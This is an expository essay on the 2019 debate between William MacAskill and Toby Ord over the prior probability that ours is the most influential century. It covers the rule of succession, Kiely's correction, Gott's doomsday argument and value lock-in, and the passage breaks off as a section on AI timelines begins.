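# Toby Ord's reply to William MacAskill on whether we live at the most influential time in history

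## MacAskill's argument and the prior it depends on

The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that we are living at the most influential time ever. The phrase comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history" and that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if it acts wisely over the next few centuries. Parfit asserted this more than he argued for it. In September 2019, William MacAskill argued in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the hypothesis is very probably false. Toby Ord replied in the comments, disagreeing mainly with MacAskill's prior, the probability given to a claim before weighing the specific evidence for it.

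Both men are philosophers and founding figures of the effective altruism movement. MacAskill taught moral philosophy at Oxford before joining Forethought, a research centre that works on AI strategy. Ord, now a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, founded Giving What We Can, a society of donors, with MacAskill. Their dispute is within longtermism, the view that our actions' effects on the very long-run future matter very greatly, or most of all. MacAskill had noticed that many longtermists he knew would put the chance that this century is the most influential ever above 30%. This struck him as odd because longtermism and the belief that this century is the most influential are quite different views with no obvious connection.

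### What "influential" means

MacAskill considers one time more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist living at the first time than at the second, provided the recipient spends it directly instead of investing it. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020), a revised version of the post for a volume on Parfit's legacy, defines a time's influentialness as how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at that time.

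The definition differs from the ordinary sense of an important time in two ways. First, it concerns how much one person can do rather than how much happens. The 20th century may have been more important than the 17th, but the 17th had about a fifth as many people, so a single altruist might have had more effect then. Second, it takes into account what people know. A hunter-gatherer who had a chance to shape the whole human future, but no way of finding this out, would have lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one.

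MacAskill chose this definition because longtermists have to decide whether to spend now or invest for later, where investing includes recruiting more people who share the aim. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, and if civilisation may last for billions of years, waiting that long uses up very little of the future. This favours waiting by default, though unusually good opportunities in the present could outweigh it. MacAskill allowed that even with a credence of only 0.1% in the hypothesis, it might be right to put significant resources into whatever would be best if it were true.

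Two views, if true, would make our time the most influential. On the time of perils view, humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before gaining the wisdom not to, and the risk of extinction will drop to a very low level if we survive this period. On the value lock-in view, some technology, usually greater-than-human AI, will soon allow one set of values to control the future indefinitely. In an interview, *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris 2020), MacAskill split the AI version of the lock-in view into the claim that one very short period settles most of how the future could go and the claim that this period is now. Much of his scepticism is about the second claim.

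### The base-rate argument

MacAskill's main argument starts with an estimate of how many centuries are to come. He took a trillion years from now, around when the last stars will form naturally, as a rough end date, and gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting that long. A trillion years is 10 billion centuries, and 0.01% of 10 billion is 1 million, so we should expect at least a million more centuries. Only one century can be the most influential, so if every century has the same chance (a uniform prior), ours has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

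MacAskill thought this figure too low because fewer people remain to be born with each century, so a very late century has little future left to influence. He therefore also tried a uniform prior over only the first tenth of civilisation's history, which gives 1 in 100,000. He called all this "very rough" and asked readers for a better prior.

We can rightly believe a claim despite its low prior, and we do so all the time. Any particular order of a shuffled deck of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet when someone deals the cards face up, we believe the order we see. But suppose the cards come out in perfect order, two to ace of clubs, then two to ace of diamonds, and so on. A shuffled deck is as likely to produce this order as any other, but a deck that nobody shuffled is quite likely to produce it. Even if we initially thought there was only a one-in-a-million chance that nobody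 had shuffled the deck, we should now think that far more likely than that a shuffle produced this order.

MacAskill calls such cases "fishy", and he thinks the hinge of history hypothesis is one of them. The rival explanation here is that we are reasoning badly. If the prior is right, hardly anyone who reasons well would conclude that they live at the hinge of history, but people who misjudge the importance of their own time could easily do so. Had we concluded that ours was the 1,047th most influential century, there would be nothing to explain. He also gives reasons to expect this mistake. Present events are more vivid to us than past or future ones. People who want more work on extinction risk have a motive to find the risk high. Such judgements also have a poor record, since people once saw grave dangers in the bicycle and the train. His chapter adds the case of Li Si, a philosopher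 of the Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival lords because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages".

MacAskill's argument that it is fishy to believe we live at the most influential time in history depends on a low prior. If people who reason well would fairly often be right to believe this about their own time, bad reasoning is no longer a much better explanation for the belief than good reasoning.

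MacAskill then asks how strong the evidence would have to be. He measures strength by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. This factor multiplies the odds on the claim, so raising its probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes a factor of about 10,000. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance (a p-value of 0.05) gives a factor of about 3, and statisticians conventionally call a factor of 100 decisive. The arguments for the time of perils or for value lock-in are informal and concern future events, and few outside critics had examined them in depth when MacAskill wrote. He saw no reason to give them much more weight than a good trial.

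MacAskill reaches the same conclusion another way. He assumes that people at the hinge of history would be certain to see apparent evidence of it, and guesses that people at other times would see such evidence 1% of the time. That is the rate we would get if one century in the past 10,000 years had offered it. He thinks this is generous to the hypothesis, given how momentous the birth of Christianity, the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the two world wars could have looked to those living through them. The Bayes factor is then at most 100, which raises prior odds of 1 to 99,999 to at most 100 to 99,999, or a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

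In a footnote, MacAskill put his own credence between 0.1% and 1%, and described it as "very made-up and very unstable". Reaching that range from a prior of 1 in 100,000 takes a Bayes factor of roughly 100 to 1,000. He was therefore already treating some general features of our time, such as its early place in history and its fast economic growth, as at least as strong as conventionally decisive evidence. Applying the same factors to a prior of 1 in 1,000 gives a credence between about 9% and 50%, which removes most of the scepticism.

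This makes it a little surprising that MacAskill came to regret how much of the discussion had gone into the prior. In the 2020 session *Q&A with Will MacAskill*, he said there was more substance in the distinctive features of the present, above all its growth rate. He had moved much further by 2025, when he said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, that detailed reasoning about how particular trends work had been predicting events better than the kind of reasoning behind his post. He also argued that the next five or ten years are special because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

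### Kiely's correction

MacAskill's original calculation also contained a mistake, which a commenter named William Kiely found. If civilisation lasts N centuries, a uniform prior gives each century a 1/N chance of being the most influential. Since we don't know N, the prior should be the expected value of 1/N, which is the average of 1/N over all possible lifespans, weighted by their probability. MacAskill had instead used one over the expected value of N. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, a reply to MacAskill's chapter, derives the same correction from the law of total probability and credits Kiely with making similar points.

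The two quantities can differ greatly, because the first depends mostly on short futures and the second on long ones. One of Kiely's examples gives civilisation a 10% chance of ending this century and otherwise has it last exactly 1,000 centuries. The average lifespan is about 900 centuries, so the original method gives about 0.11%. The corrected method gives 10% × 1 plus 90% × 1/1,000, which is 10.09%. The original answer must be wrong, because Kiely was comparing this century only with later ones, and if there are no later ones, this century is the most influential by default. The prior therefore cannot be lower than the chance of extinction this century, and anyone who puts that chance at even 0.1% is committed to a prior at least a hundred times MacAskill's 1 in 100,000.

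Kiely's other example assumes a constant 1% risk of extinction per century. The chance of lasting exactly n centuries is then 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing each chance by n and adding the results gives about 4.65%. The average lifespan is 100 centuries, so the original method would give 1%.

Kiely also pointed out that MacAskill's probabilities total more than 1. Some century has to be the most influential of those still to come, so the chances across all possible centuries must total exactly 1. MacAskill's model allows for 10 billion centuries and gives each a 1 in a million chance, which makes the total 10,000. The corrected method avoids this problem. With a steady 1% risk, the chance of being the most influential is 4.65% for the first century, 3.65% for the second and about 3.16% for the third. The chance falls because a later century can be the most influential only in futures that last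 long enough to contain it. So a prior that is uniform within each possible history still declines over time when we don't know how long history will be.

If we also count the roughly 2,000 centuries our species has already existed, n is at least 2,001 and the prior cannot exceed 1 in 2,001. Mogensen gives two reasons why this does not save MacAskill's argument. First, nobody can send resources to the past, so only the comparison with the future matters for deciding whether to spend or invest. Second, MacAskill believes that our time is more influential than any before it.

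### The retreat to an enormous future

MacAskill conceded to Kiely that he had "messed up this bit", and that the correct average brings the chance close to what it would be if few people were ever going to live. But he added that being the most influential person matters much less in a small history than in a vast one, and that a longtermist should care about the vast one. So, he argued, we should assume a large future and apply the uniform prior within it.

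In March 2020 MacAskill added a correction to the post, saying that the prior that ours is the most influential century is 1/n if civilisation lasts n centuries, and that the claim to discuss is both that this is the most influential century and that an enormous future lies ahead. He now derived the prior from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption. In MacAskill's version, before looking at the evidence you should treat yourself as equally likely to be anyone in a given possible world. For someone in Scotland, the prior chance of being among the 100 funniest people there is then 100 in 5.4 million.

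The chapter applies the principle to people instead of centuries, which gives far more extreme numbers. If humanity settles 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, there may be a trillion trillion people to come, and the chance that we are among the million most influential is 1 in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is 1 in 100 million, and raising that to a credence of 1 in 10 would require a Bayes factor of about 10 million.

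The narrower claim is still worth testing. Many who believe we live at the hinge of history think that if humanity survives the next few centuries, ours will turn out to have been the decisive time. Anyone who believes this and also thinks survival is reasonably likely has to give a substantial probability to the claim both that humanity will survive and that ours is the decisive time. MacAskill thinks Parfit would have been committed to a probability of more than 10%.

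But assuming survival removes much of what made the hypothesis matter. Kiely objects that people in a short history may have had the power to make it a long one. If altruists save their money instead of funding direct work that could have prevented extinction, their choice matters enormously even though history turns out to be short. Mogensen similarly objects to defining the hinge of history hypothesis to include the claim that humanity will last for a very long time. Knowing that hypothesis to be true would remove any urgency from reducing extinction risk this century, which is close to the opposite of what Parfit meant. Mogensen suggests requiring only that the expected future population be astronomical. Kiely's correction then applies again, so a 10% chance that the present generation is the last yields a prior at least thirteen orders of magnitude above 1 in a million trillion.

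MacAskill can avoid this by keeping the double claim, but then the uniform prior has to be right for histories that last millions of centuries, where short futures no longer support the other side. Ord had questioned the uniform prior from the start. In his first comment on MacAskill's post, he agreed that the evidence probably could not meet the bar this prior sets, but he said that the prior, which "actually does most of the work", should diminish over time.

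## Ord's alternative: a prior that falls over time

Ord gave two reasons for thinking the prior should fall over time. One applies to any range with no fixed end. If history could go on forever, the centuries can't all have the same chance of being the most influential, because even a tiny fixed chance, added up over enough centuries, would exceed 1. MacAskill avoided this by choosing an end date, but his prior then depends heavily on that date. If he had taken ten trillion years instead of one trillion, and kept his 0.01% chance of civilisation lasting that long, his prior would have been ten times lower, although nothing we know about the present would have changed.

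His other reason is pre-emption. Some events can happen only once because they settle the long-run future. Ord's examples are value lock-in and existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for instance through extinction). Such an event can happen in a given century only if it hasn't happened in an earlier one. So even if no century is inherently more dangerous than another, the event is more likely to happen in an early century than in a late one.

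### Hazard rates and the rule of succession

Suppose every century has the same chance, h, of containing a pivotal event if none has happened before. This chance is the hazard rate. The event can come in century n only if the previous n − 1 centuries pass without it, so its probability is h(1 − h)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls exponentially as n grows. With a hazard rate of 1%, the probability is 1% for the first century, about 0.37% for the 101st and less than 0.01% for the 501st.

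We don't know the hazard rate h, though, so Ord considered the case where every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance that n centuries pass without the event is then the average of (1 − h)ⁿ over those values, which is 1/(n+1). For n+1 centuries, it is 1/(n+2). The difference, 1/((n+1)(n+2)), is the chance that the event comes in century n+1. If we already know that the first n centuries passed without it, we divide this by 1/(n+1) to get 1/(n+2). This is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the early 19th century by asking how likely a run of white balls from an urn is to end on the next draw.

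The chance falls here even though the hazard rate is constant, because each quiet century is evidence that the rate is low. Ord returned to this mathematics four years later in *The Lindy Effect* (2023), where he asks why things that have lasted a long time often go on to last longer. One of his answers is that we may be learning how durable they were all along. A radioactive sample of unknown half-life doesn't become more stable while we watch it, but the longer it goes without decaying, the longer we should expect it to last. The economist Martin Weitzman had found the same pattern in discounting, where the effective rate declines over time if we are unsure which constant rate is right.

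The paper shows how far the result depends on Ord's assumptions, though it doesn't discuss the hinge of history. If time is continuous and the hazard rate could be anything from zero up to some ceiling, the chance of the event per unit of time after a long quiet period t approaches 1/t, whatever the ceiling. If the hazard is rising in proportion to time, a version of the result still holds, with the chance approaching 2/t. The result fails if we know that the hazard is above some fixed minimum, or if the hazard is rising exponentially, as it would be if new technology were making a pivotal event exponentially more likely.

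Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior to one that gives every hazard rate the same probability, because he thinks rates near zero and near one are more likely than those in between. He describes its graph as bucket-shaped. The rule of succession works as though we had seen one event and one quiet period before we began counting, while the Jeffreys prior works as though we had seen half of each. Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance of an event in the next period after n quiet ones is therefore ½ divided by n+1, or 1/(2n+2). Ord pointed out that this makes his own case a little harder.

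*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If none of them contained a pivotal event, the chance of one this century is 1 in 2,002 by the rule of succession and 1 in 4,002 with the Jeffreys prior. Ord rounded these to 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000, saying that the extra 2 is "just an artefact of how we cut up the time periods".

That is right in this case, but how we divide time can matter a lot. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. If we treat the decade as a single trial, the rule gives a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. If we treat it as ten one-year trials, the chance is 11/21. As the trials become shorter, the chance that a quiet period of length T will continue for a further time t approaches T/(T+t), which is 1/2 for the earthquakes.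 For one more century after 2,000 quiet ones, this formula puts the chance of an event at 1 in 2,001, so rounding barely changes Ord's result. How we divide time matters only when the period we are forecasting is long compared with the period we have observed.

### How fast the prior falls

Ord also said that his model gives each order of magnitude of time an equal unconditional chance of containing the pivotal event. Centuries 1 to 10 would then be as likely to contain it as centuries 10 to 100, or 100 to 1,000. He found this more intuitive than giving each century an equal chance.

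But the rule of succession implies otherwise. The chance of getting through n centuries without the event is 1/(n+1), so the chance that it happens in the first 10 centuries is 1 − 1/11, or 91%. The chance is about 8% for centuries 11 to 100 and about 0.9% for centuries 101 to 1,000. The chance given that the event hasn't happened yet stays nearly constant. If it doesn't happen in the first 10 centuries, there is an 89% chance that it happens by century 100, and if it doesn't happen in the first 100, there is a 90% chance that it happens by century 1,000.

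For each order of magnitude to have an equal unconditional chance, the probability would have to fall as 1/n. This can't work over an infinite range, because infinitely many equal chances can't add up to 1. Later in the thread, Ord said that his prior falls roughly as 1/n², which fits the rule of succession. The Jeffreys prior falls more slowly, roughly as 1/n^1.5, and gives about a 68% chance of the event each time the quiet period grows tenfold.

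Ord's figure of 1 in 2,002 for our century assumes that the first 2,000 centuries had no pivotal event. Before those centuries, the chance that the first pivotal event would come in century 2,001 was 1/(2,001 × 2,002), or about 1 in 4 million, which is lower than MacAskill's 1 in a million. Ord's figure is higher only because we know that no pivotal event came earlier, and he later admitted that his prior makes such a long quiet period surprising.

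### Counting by lives

So far, the calculation has given a century in the Stone Age the same weight as a century now. Ord thinks we should instead measure history in lives, or in years of life, using "a clock that ticks as each lifetime ends". He estimates that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive today, which makes the next century more like 1/20 of human history than 1/2,000. The chance of a pivotal event this century is then 1 in 20 by the rule of succession, or 1 in 40 with the Jeffreys prior.

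This step raises the estimate a hundredfold, so it matters far more than the choice between the two formulas. In effect, it assumes that every life, not every century, has the same chance of bringing about a pivotal event. That makes sense for events that people cause, such as the release of an engineered pathogen, but less sense for an asteroid impact, which doesn't become more likely when more people are alive.

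Ord's 1 in 20 now looks too low, even on his own assumptions. The most widely used count comes from the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a demographic research organisation. Its *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022, and that 6.8% of them, or about 1 in 15, were alive that year. More importantly, fewer people are alive at one moment than will be born over a century. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, report 132 million births in 2025 and United Nations projections of around 135 million a year for the next two decades, followed by a slow decline later in the century. This suggests roughly 12.5 billion births over the next hundred years.

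Adding the next century's births to the about 117.5 billion people born by now makes 130 billion, and those births are a little under 10% of the total. So the chance of a pivotal event is about 1 in 10 by the rule of succession and about 1 in 20 with the Jeffreys prior, or twice what Ord said. Counting deaths instead of births is closer to Ord's description of the clock and gives about 1 in 11 by the rule of succession. One commenter on the thread preferred to count years of life, which gives between 1 in 7 and 1 in 14 because people now live longer.

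The least certain number here is how many people lived in the distant past. PRB assumes that life expectancy was only about ten years for most of human history, which implies a very high birth rate. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) disputes this because it found no documented population with a life expectancy that low over a sustained period. It estimates that 66 billion people have ever lived, with a range of about 54 to 83 billion. With 66 billion, the rule of succession gives about 1 in 6 for the next century. The number of births over the next century is also uncertain, but matters less. If there are only 10 billion, the estimate based on PRB's count falls to about 1 in 13. None of these changes brings the estimate close to MacAskill's prior.

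### What a different prior does to the conclusion

The table shows how several priors change when the evidence has a Bayes factor of 3, as in a just-significant trial, or 100, which counts as decisive.

| Prior | Probability after a factor of 3 | Probability after a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill) | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 4,002 (Jeffreys, by centuries) | 0.07% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 2,002 (rule of succession, by centuries) | 0.15% | 4.8% |
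| 1 in 40 (Jeffreys, by lives) | 7% | 72% |
| 1 in 20 (rule of succession, by lives) | 14% | 84% |

The same decisive evidence gives a probability of 0.1% under MacAskill's prior and 84% under Ord's. Even the weak evidence raises the 1 in 20 prior above 10%. The table also shows that Ord's case depends heavily on counting by lives. If we count by centuries, evidence with a factor of 100 still leaves the probability below 5%.

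But the two priors are for different claims. Ord's 1 in 20 is the chance that a pivotal event happens this century, although he later called it the prior for the hinge of history hypothesis. A century could contain a pivotal event that nobody could influence, or an earlier century might have offered a better chance to prepare for it. Suppose that a century with a pivotal event has only a 1 in 10 chance of being the most influential. Ord's 1 in 20 then becomes 1 in 200, and a Bayes factor of 100 raises it to about 33% instead of 84%. This estimate may be too low, because our century could also be the most influential if the pivotal event comes later and depends on what we do now. In either case, the difference weakens Ord's result but does not restore MacAskill's.

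Ord's prior already takes into account our early place in history, which MacAskill counted as evidence. Someone who starts from 1 in 20 therefore can't also include it in the Bayes factor without counting it twice.

Ord didn't expect to persuade MacAskill that his prior was right. He said that choosing a prior is "a bit of an art, rather like choice of axioms". He argued that MacAskill's conclusion follows only if you are firmly committed to a prior like MacAskill's. If you think there is a 90% chance that 1 in 100,000 is right and a 10% chance that 1 in 20 is, your overall prior is about 0.5%, which is 500 times MacAskill's. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 then raises it to about 33%. The 90% and 10% are your current confidence in each prior, after accounting for how quiet history has been so far.

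### Gott's argument and the long future

Ord mentioned that the astrophysicist Richard Gott's doomsday argument gives the same kind of prior. Gott assumed that, if we know nothing else about something, we are equally likely to be observing it at any point in its lifespan. There is then a 50% chance that we are in the first half, in which case it will last at least as long again, and a 10% chance that we are in the first tenth. In general, the chance that its total lifespan will be more than x times its present age is 1/x. Equivalently, something that has lasted for a time T has a T/(T+t) chance of lasting for a further time t, which is the continuous form of the rule of succession.

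Gott first used the method in 1969 to predict that the Berlin Wall would stand for between 2.66 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. He also tested it on the 44 Broadway plays that were running on the day his 1993 paper appeared. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within his 95% range. That range is very wide, from 1/39 of a play's current age to 39 times that age for its further run, which makes the result less impressive. Ord also shows that the method can give the right odds and still give bad estimates. If you guessed, in every year of every person's life, that they would live for as many more years as they had already lived, your guesses would be too high exactly as often as too low. But they would generally be far too low for children, who would be given only a few more years, and far too high for 80-year-olds, who would be given another 80.

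For humanity, Ord counts people instead of years. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so there is an even chance that at most another 100 billion will follow, and a 1 in a million chance that we are among the first millionth of all people.

A commenter saw a problem in Ord's prior for people working to prevent extinction. On this prior, it isn't very unlikely that we have great influence, but most of that probability comes from cases where the future is short. Great influence over a long future is still very improbable. If there will be a trillion trillion people, as in one of the scenarios in MacAskill's chapter, only about 1 in 9 trillion of them have been born so far, and the prior gives a history that long about the same chance. The commenter thought the only solution was to add the observation that we live extremely early, which would itself need explaining.

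Ord replied that he used to share this intuition but that the mathematics contradicts it. A very long future is improbable, but the number of people it would contain offsets the low probability. The total number of people who will ever live has a 9% chance of being between 10 and 100 times the number so far, and a 0.9% chance of being between 100 and 1,000 times that number. The second range is a tenth as likely, but its populations are ten times larger, so both ranges add the same amount to the expected total. That amount is about 2.3 times the number of people who have lived so far, or roughly 270 billion people. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the expected total is infinite.

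This defends work on extinction risk in terms of expected value, but it doesn't make it more probable that we live at the hinge of a very long history. So Ord's prior weakens MacAskill's original claim much more than the narrower claim he adopted after Kiely's correction, which also requires an enormous future. Ord acknowledged that his answer was not quite about influence, and said he didn't think work on extinction risk had needed defending against this challenge.

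He also admitted that the result "may be quite brittle". If we were certain that there would never be more than 10¹⁰⁰ people, he said, the expected total wouldn't be all that high. It would be about 24 trillion, or some 200 times the number of people so far. With a limit of a trillion trillion people, it would be about 3.5 trillion. The commenter compared Ord's sum to the St Petersburg paradox, a game that pays 2ᵏ with probability 1/2ᵏ for every whole number k and so has an infinite expected payoff. If the game pays 1.99ᵏ instead, the expected payoff is only 199.

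Ord makes a similar point in his later paper. When a distribution has an infinite average, the average depends entirely on extreme cases far beyond anything we have observed, and a factor missing from the model could rule them out. He is less worried about using such a distribution to estimate the median, which for humanity is only about as many future people as have already lived.

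## MacAskill's objections to Ord's prior, and Ord's answers

In his reply, MacAskill pointed out that Ord's prior is for a pivotal event, whereas his own is for "I am at the most influential time ever" or, as he now preferred to put it, "I am one of the most influential people ever". Both men rely on a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. MacAskill thought we should use such a principle sparingly, because applying it to several different claims can produce contradictory probabilities. He gave two reasons for applying it to his claim rather than Ord's. First, we know how often his claim is true, because exactly one person is the most influential, however many people ever live. Second, his claim is the one that matters for action, because a lock-in event could be likely this century yet beyond our influence, in which case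 we should save our money for people who can do more.

MacAskill agreed with Ord that the prior should range over people rather than centuries, but drew the opposite conclusion. Ord argued that a more populous century has more chances to contain a pivotal event, while MacAskill pointed out that it is also harder for any one person to influence. A uniform prior over only the first 100 billion people gives each of them a 1 in 1 million chance of being among the 100,000 most influential. MacAskill acknowledged that few people try to influence the long-run future, which improves the odds for those who do.

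MacAskill also had a less technical objection. He thought it would be extraordinary if almost everything about the fate of the universe were decided at one point in time, that point were basically now, and hardly anyone else had noticed. If a choice of prior made all this unsurprising, he felt "like a rabbit is being pulled out of a hat".

### Superlatives and events

Under the rule of succession, the first person who ever lived should have been 50% confident that they were the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow. MacAskill thought this was clearly wrong. A commenter added that the rule would work just as badly for estimating which day was the hottest on Earth or which year had the most supernovas.

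Ord agreed that the rule doesn't suit superlatives when we know the total population. He would use it when we have almost no idea how many people there will be. In that case the first person is much more likely than the thousandth to be the strongest, because the thousandth may never exist. He would also use it when an early event pre-empts later ones, as extinction or lock-in would. He added that if humanity ended next century, it would hardly be surprising if this century or the next were the most influential. That still depends on whether anyone could have affected the outcome.

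MacAskill also objected that the probabilities don't add up to 1. If only three people ever live, the rule gives the first a 1/2 chance of being the most influential, the second 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and the third 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. These total 3/4, but one of the three has to be the most influential.

The missing quarter is the chance that the event never happens, which is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. One of any three people must be the strongest, but none of them has to cause an extinction or a lock-in. So MacAskill's example shows that the rule can't be a prior for a superlative. This counts against Ord's description of his 5% as a prior for the hinge of history hypothesis itself, but not against his use of the rule for events.

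Another commenter argued from history that a prior like MacAskill's would have made it very improbable that life would reach the Moon within humanity's first million years, or that the first 10,000 years of farming would lead to the modern world. Someone else replied that a prior like Ord's makes it very improbable that these things would take so long, so the historical record doesn't favour either prior. They also thought that "firsts" and "mosts" need different priors. The first year in which anyone is called Steve probably comes early, but the year with the most Steves could come at any time.

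### Where to start counting

Ord began his count with *Homo sapiens*. MacAskill asked why he shouldn't begin with the information age, the industrial revolution, civilisation, the genus *Homo* or the first mammals. If we count by centuries, starting with the industrial revolution gives roughly a 1 in 4 chance of a pivotal event this century, while starting with the first mammals, some 200 million years ago, gives about 1 in 2 million.

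Ord accepted that a vague starting point causes problems for the rule, but said it matters much less if we count people, because populations were so small for so long. This works for early starting dates, since starting with the genus *Homo* instead of our own species adds relatively few lives. It works less well for recent dates, because starting at the industrial revolution would leave out most of the people ever born and raise the estimate considerably.

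One commenter defended Ord by pointing out that a uniform prior needs an arbitrary end date as well as an arbitrary start date. MacAskill had a partial answer. The chance that he is the funniest person in Scotland is 1 in 5 million, in Britain 1 in 65 million, and in the world 1 in 7.5 billion. These chances don't conflict, because each is the answer to a different question. But moving Ord's start date changes the answer to the same question, whether there will be a pivotal event this century.

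MacAskill's last worry, which he held with less confidence, was that the rule gives overlapping hypotheses the same probability. A lock-in of some values this century gets the same probability as a lock-in of specifically hedonistic utilitarian, Kantian or fascist values, although each specific lock-in is only one way for some values to be locked in. At 1 in 20 each, 21 incompatible kinds of lock-in would have a total probability of 105%.

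Ord answered that each kind of event needs its own starting prior. You could estimate how long it would take for the event to have a 1/2 chance of having happened, then use the rule only to update your estimate as time passes without the event. This is a sensible repair, but the rule was attractive partly because it supplied the starting point. Ord's 1 in 20 now depends on a judgement about how long pivotal events take.

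### Does the uniform prior prove too much?

Ord also objected that if extinction this century would give this century a decent chance of being the most influential, a tiny prior for the hinge of history implies that the chance of extinction is tiny too. If a century in which humanity dies out has a 1 in 10 chance of being the most influential, MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100,000 limits the chance of extinction this century to 1 in 10,000. Even decisive evidence, with a Bayes factor of 100, only raises the limit to about 1%. The same argument applies to lock-in. Ord found this "fishy", borrowing MacAskill's word, especially because the low prior came from an assumption about how long civilisation will last that is compatible with a 50% chance of extinction in the next century.

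MacAskill's later version of the claim assumes an enormous future, so the part of this objection about extinction doesn't apply to it. The part about lock-in still applies, because a future with locked-in values can be enormous too.

Ord compared MacAskill's reasoning to that of Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher". In the story, which Bostrom and Ćirković retell in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, physicists have narrowed the theories of the universe to two. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. Physical considerations favour neither, but a simple experiment could decide between them. A philosopher tells the physicists not to bother with it, arguing that the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times more likely. In a sequel, the philosopher bets on this kind of reasoning, loses ten thousand dollars,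 and is still confident enough to accept the same bet again.

The comparison is only an analogy, because the original story is an objection to the self-indication assumption, under which your existence is evidence for theories with more observers. MacAskill's low prior rests instead on the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were a random member of a given population. He also accepts the self-indication assumption, so the story does count against one of his views, but not against the self-sampling assumption.

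Haggstrom (2022), in *Another presumptuous philosopher*, gives a matching case against self-sampling. Humanity is alone in the universe and certain to survive until the end of time, and two theories differ on how far away that end is. The self-sampling philosopher says the shorter future is a trillion times more likely, because otherwise we would be implausibly early. Haggstrom concludes that we are still confused about this kind of reasoning and may have to accept something unpleasant whichever principle we choose. This is awkward for Ord too, because he had noted that his prior matches Gott's doomsday argument, which favours short futures in much the same way.

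Ord returned to the general issue a few months later in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He rejected the idea that anyone who raises a radical possibility must start from a tiny probability and argue upward. He thought a sceptical prior might be socially useful, for instance by limiting false positives, but that we should aim to be realistic rather than sceptical. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, worried that this would leave us with far too much to be afraid of, since we are most uncertain about things we haven't thought of. Ord agreed that we need some positive reason to take a particular risk seriously.

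### The quiet past

A commenter raised the hardest problem for Ord by asking how likely it was, on his prior, that the most influential century had already happened. Ord answered "quite high" and admitted that MacAskill's prior didn't have this problem. The rule of succession gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without a pivotal event. Ord thought this reflected poorly on the prior but didn't quite rule it out. The Jeffreys prior does much better, giving a chance of about 1 in 79, because it puts more weight on hazard rates near zero.

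The exact figure depends on how we divide time. In their earthquake example, Sevilla and Erdil find that the chance of a decade without an earthquake, before any observations, is 1/2 if we treat the decade as one trial and 1/11 if we treat it as ten one-year trials. Dividing human history into years instead of centuries would make Ord's problem a hundred times worse.

Ord suggested that the pivotal event might already have happened. MacAskill had raised the Axial Age, the period in the first millennium BCE when several major religious and philosophical traditions took shape, as a candidate. But he replied that if lock-in means that everyone afterwards has the same values, we can be very confident that it hasn't happened. The fact that humanity hasn't gone extinct is harder to interpret, since nobody would be here to notice if it had.

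MacAskill then objected to Ord's argument from mixing priors, asking whether 2,000 quiet centuries shouldn't shift our confidence heavily towards priors with a very low hazard rate.

For example, suppose you start by giving equal weight to the rule of succession, Beta(1, 1), and a prior on which the chance of an event starts at about one in a million per century, Beta(1, 1,000,000). The chance of 2,000 centuries without an event is 1 in 2,001 on the first prior and 99.8% on the second. After seeing 2,000 such centuries, you should therefore have only about 0.05% confidence in the rule of succession, and the chance of an event in the next century is about 1 in 800,000. If you instead update each prior separately and average the two forecasts, you get about 1 in 4,000, which is 200 times higher. That average is right only if you still give the two priors equal weight after seeing the 2,000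 centuries.

Ord conceded the point. He had been thinking of mixing priors that were already updated on history, and he said that mixing them before updating might be better and would "lessen or eliminate the effect". To have 10% confidence in the rule of succession today, with the rest in the one-in-a-million prior, you would have had to start more than 99.5% confident in it. With the Jeffreys prior in place of the rule of succession, you would have had to start about 90% confident.

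### Starting from a lower probability

This mixture combines a prior that makes our quiet past astonishing with one that makes an event this century almost impossible, and it has nothing in between. Davidson developed a way to fill the gap in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He was forecasting when researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. He thanked both MacAskill and Ord for their comments.

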